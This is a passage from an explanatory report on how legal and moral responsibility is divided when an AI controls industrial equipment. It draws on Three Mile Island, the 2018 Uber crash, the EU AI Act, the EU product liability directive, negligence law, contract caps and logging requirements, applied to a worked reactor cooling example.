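*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on someone who had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank.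 Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but points to the control-room design, a clogged filter that managers had known about for weeks, and shortcuts taken in valve tests to save money. A few famous accidents can't show how often blame is misplaced, but they do show that it happens because the operator's mistake is easier to describe than the reasons for it, which are spread over years and several companies.

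### Disputes so far

Courts have had few chances to decide between these views for industrial AI. Hnatushenko and colleagues report that insurers can't price cover for autonomous drilling, partly because there are no legal precedents. In another field, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

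The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had designed the job, and people monitor a system poorly when it almost never needs them. Uber paid money, but the driver faced prison. A control-room operator who had approved the 45 percent setting could end up in a similar position.

### Which humans?

In their guidance, CISA and its partners hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, which rules out blaming the software but doesn't identify which humans are responsible. They do ask for clear roles, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident, and for the chief executive's commitment. For the reactor, the people responsible could be the manager who approved closed-loop control, the engineer who set the valve limits, the developer who tested the model, the supervisor who scheduled the thermometer's cleaning and the operator on shift. Each should answer for the decision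 they made, if they had the means to make it well.

The idea of meaningful human control, which began in the debate over autonomous weapons, supports this wider list. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes two conditions. "Tracing" requires at least one person who can control the system and bear moral responsibility for what it does. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to human reasons and intentions. Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls when the accident happens, so an engineer who set a limit a year earlier can meet the tracing condition. The tracking condition fails if the AI saves steam when the people who run the plant would have put cooling first.

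Adding a person to the process therefore doesn't by itself provide someone who can fairly be held responsible for the harm. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) advise lawmakers to regulate the combined system of human and machine instead of just adding a human. Chiodo and colleagues add that when the person and the machine exchange decisions more often, the result becomes easier to explain but responsibility for it becomes harder to assign. A single "approve" button identifies a responsible person but does little to explain the result.

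### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. At a plant, these are usually the vendor and the plant owner. Most of their duties aren't in force yet and will apply only to high-risk systems, so the example here is a district heating company's boiler rather than the reactor, and we assume the boiler's AI counts as high-risk.

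The provider has to manage the system's risks, test and document it, build in logging, write instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The heating company has to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must make sure any input data it controls suits the purpose, which arguably covers readings from a dirty thermometer. If the company sees a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

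The heating company becomes the provider itself in any of these cases:

- It builds the AI for its own use.
- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for instance by letting a frozen controller learn continuously when the original provider hadn't planned for that.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by connecting a program sold for forecasting fuel demand to the burner.

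In the last three cases, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. It must still supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A company that retrains a vendor's controller may therefore have to prove that the controller is safe without having seen the original training data. The company should ask for that information before changing the controller.

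Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, but the Act gives injured people no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so compensation depends on product liability and national law.

### Defective products in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, without proof that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning.

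Both the technician and the driver could claim compensation from the AI's manufacturer. The plant owner couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its damaged reactor, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes. It also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. The manufacturer of an adaptive controller would have an obvious reason to use this defence, since the plant's own data changed the controller. But the defence fails if the defect is due to software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control. A vendor that maintains the reactor's AI remotely would therefore find it hard to blame the plant for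 the changes between January and June.

The vendor could still argue that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to reveal the defect, though member states may remove that defence. If its AI is only a component of a larger product, the vendor can also try to prove that the defect came from that product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

A plant owner can also become liable as a manufacturer. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. According to DataGuidance,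 a legal information service, a modification through an update or continuous learning can count as substantial. If the vendor foresaw the learning in its original risk assessment, it stays responsible for the result, but if the owner switched on learning that the vendor had disabled, the owner probably becomes responsible instead.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard with a neural network. A court must therefore presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is at least likely. Htin overstates this presumption by describing it as following from the difficulty alone. A court will also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act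 could therefore help an injured person's claim.

If the operator carelessly approved the 45 percent setting, the manufacturer still owes the driver full compensation, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce it. But if the vapour had burned the operator, that carelessness could have reduced the operator's own compensation.

### Negligence and employers' duties

In the United States and the United Kingdom, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused the harm. Some American courts test reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

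B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Htin argues that the formula fails when the precaution is human vigilance, because checking an output that no person can assess would take unlimited effort. Htin would therefore require companies that deploy AI to design the oversight task around human abilities, and would presume developers negligent for unexplained harm unless they followed a recognised safety standard. This is a proposal; American courts generally still require the injured person to prove negligence.

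The formula works well enough for equipment. In the layer calculation, letting the AI and the SIS share a thermometer added 0.0001 explosions a year. If an explosion would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. A separate thermometer costs less, at $2,000 a year, so leaving it out is negligent. If an explosion would cost only $10 million, the expected loss falls to $1,000 a year, and the owner is not negligent under the formula.

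British safety law is stricter. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts read this as requiring an employer to adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Twice the expected loss may well not be grossly disproportionate, so the owner might have to install the thermometer in both cases. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The Act also imposes duties on equipment suppliers and employees, and prosecutors can charge a director whose neglect contributed to the offence. American law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and the federal safety agency fines the employer, not the operator.

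The technician's claim would go to different companies in the two countries. In most American states, an injured worker receives workers' compensation and can't also sue the employer for negligence, but can sue the AI's vendor or the integrator. A British technician can sue the employer. Under a 1969 act, the employer is also liable for defects in its equipment caused by a manufacturer's fault, though it is less clear whether the act covers software on its own. So the company an injured worker sues may not be the one that could most easily have prevented the accident.

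The driver can sue the plant owner in both countries, but what the driver has to prove depends on the AI's control role. Employers pay for their employees' negligence at work, so an operator's careless approval is enough to make the owner liable. An AI isn't a legal person and can't be negligent, so in closed-loop control the driver has to show earlier human carelessness, such as a missed inspection or a badly chosen limit, and will need the plant's records to do it.

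### What a contract can shift

A contract can divide the cost of harm between the companies that sign it, but it can't remove an injured person's rights under the European Union's directive. In the UK, it can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. It also can't transfer the duties that the owner owes to a regulator.

Suppose the driver's injuries cost €2 million and the damaged plant €10 million, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €300,000. The driver can claim the full €2 million from the vendor, because the cap doesn't bind someone who never signed the contract. The plant owner can probably recover only €300,000 of its €10 million. If the driver sues the owner and the owner then seeks reimbursement from the vendor, the cap may apply to that claim too. An owner should therefore compare the cap with its possible losses before letting the AI control equipment,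 and check that the vendor has the insurance to pay.

The directive also lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree in advance to bear the cost of compensation itself rather than recover it from that company.

Older contracts may not mention AI. Hnatushenko and colleagues write that the drilling industry's standard contracts are written for a human driller in physical control and contain no clause on autonomous operation. A contract for the reactor should specify who pays for harm in each control role, who may change that role, and who gets the logs after an accident. A handbook sentence making operators "responsible for all AI actions" gives them no extra power to prevent those actions, and a court needn't accept it as a fair division of duties.

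### One cooling action under three control roles

The table applies this to the 45 percent setting. In the adaptive case, the controller has also adjusted its model to match the false readings, so the forecast error that should have raised an alarm has disappeared.

| Control role | Who could have prevented it | Who must account for it | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: the operator approves 45 percent | Owner, by cleaning the thermometer and showing a second measurement. Operator, if that measurement was on the screen and there was time to check it. Developer, by testing with a drifting sensor | Owner, for instruments, training and workload. Operator, for a check that was possible. Developer, for any weakness it didn't disclose | Owner, including for the operator's negligence. AI manufacturer, if the product was defective. The operator personally, in rare cases |
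| Closed loop: the AI sets 45 percent | Owner and integrator, with a minimum opening for the peak and a separate thermometer. Developer, with an alarm on forecast errors. Operator, only if an alarm left enough time | Whoever approved the limits and handover rules. Operator, only for the response to an alarm | Owner, for its own failings. AI manufacturer. Integrator, if its work was careless or its component defective |
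| Adaptive: the AI has also learned from the false readings | As in closed loop, plus whoever let the model change during a batch without an independent check | Whoever approved the learning method and its bounds. Developer, for a known way in which the method fails | As in closed loop. The owner may also count as a manufacturer if it enabled learning that the vendor hadn't foreseen |

The first row changes if the operator had no second measurement. In that case, the operator couldn't have prevented the accident and isn't answerable for failing to, even though the log shows an approval. A high ResQu score wouldn't change this, because it estimates influence, not fault.

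The owner appears in every row because it maintains the thermometer. If an error in the vendor's update had been the cause, and the owner had tested that update as agreed, the developer would be listed first in the first two columns. The driver might still sue the owner first, because the owner's name is on the gate.

### Records for reconstructing the event

An investigator needs to know what the AI received, what it did and what anyone could have done about it. The plant should keep these records, all on one synchronised clock:

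- the model version, with its parameter values at that minute
- every reading the AI received, and readings from instruments it didn't use
- its forecast, its output and the confidence it assigned to them
- the control role, valve limits and timeout in force, and who last changed each
- the command sent to the valve and the valve's measured position
- the alarms and values on the operator's screen
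- what the operator did and when, including any attempt to switch the AI off
- when the limiter, the fallback controller and the SIS acted

In the example, the cooling water's outlet temperature would reveal the false thermometer reading, and the old parameter values would show whether the model had adapted to it. The screen record would show whether the operator could have noticed. Without the valve's measured position, investigators couldn't rule out a stuck valve, as in Louisville.

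Hnatushenko and colleagues propose a similar "black box" for drilling, which would also record up to three actions that the AI evaluated and rejected. To save space, it would keep only the last 60 seconds unless something unusual happened. That would be too short for the reactor, where the deposit grew for an hour before anything looked unusual. They fear that a full log would run to petabytes, but this seems too high for the control data alone. At five records a second, three weeks of drilling produce about 9 million records, or roughly 90 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each. The reactor's controller acts only 720 times a day, so ten years of records of the same size would take roughly 26 gigabytes.

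Ten years is a sensible period to keep control logs. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. But under the European Union's product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and generally up to ten years after the product entered service. An owner that deletes its logs after six months may have no evidence to defend itself or to show that the vendor was at fault.

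Rules and proposals also differ on who may see the records. Hnatushenko and colleagues would give regulators access with no exemption for trade secrets. The directive lets courts order disclosure and protect confidential information during the case. A plant owner can avoid part of this dispute by writing access rights into the contract and storing a copy of the records where neither the vendor nor the AI can alter it.

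A log can also mislead, because an entry such as "Operator approved, 14:03:12" looks like a decision even if the screen showed one false number and gave the operator ten seconds to respond. For each approval, the log should record what the operator could see and how much time was left. An investigator should ask the operator about the approval before the company issues a statement on human error.
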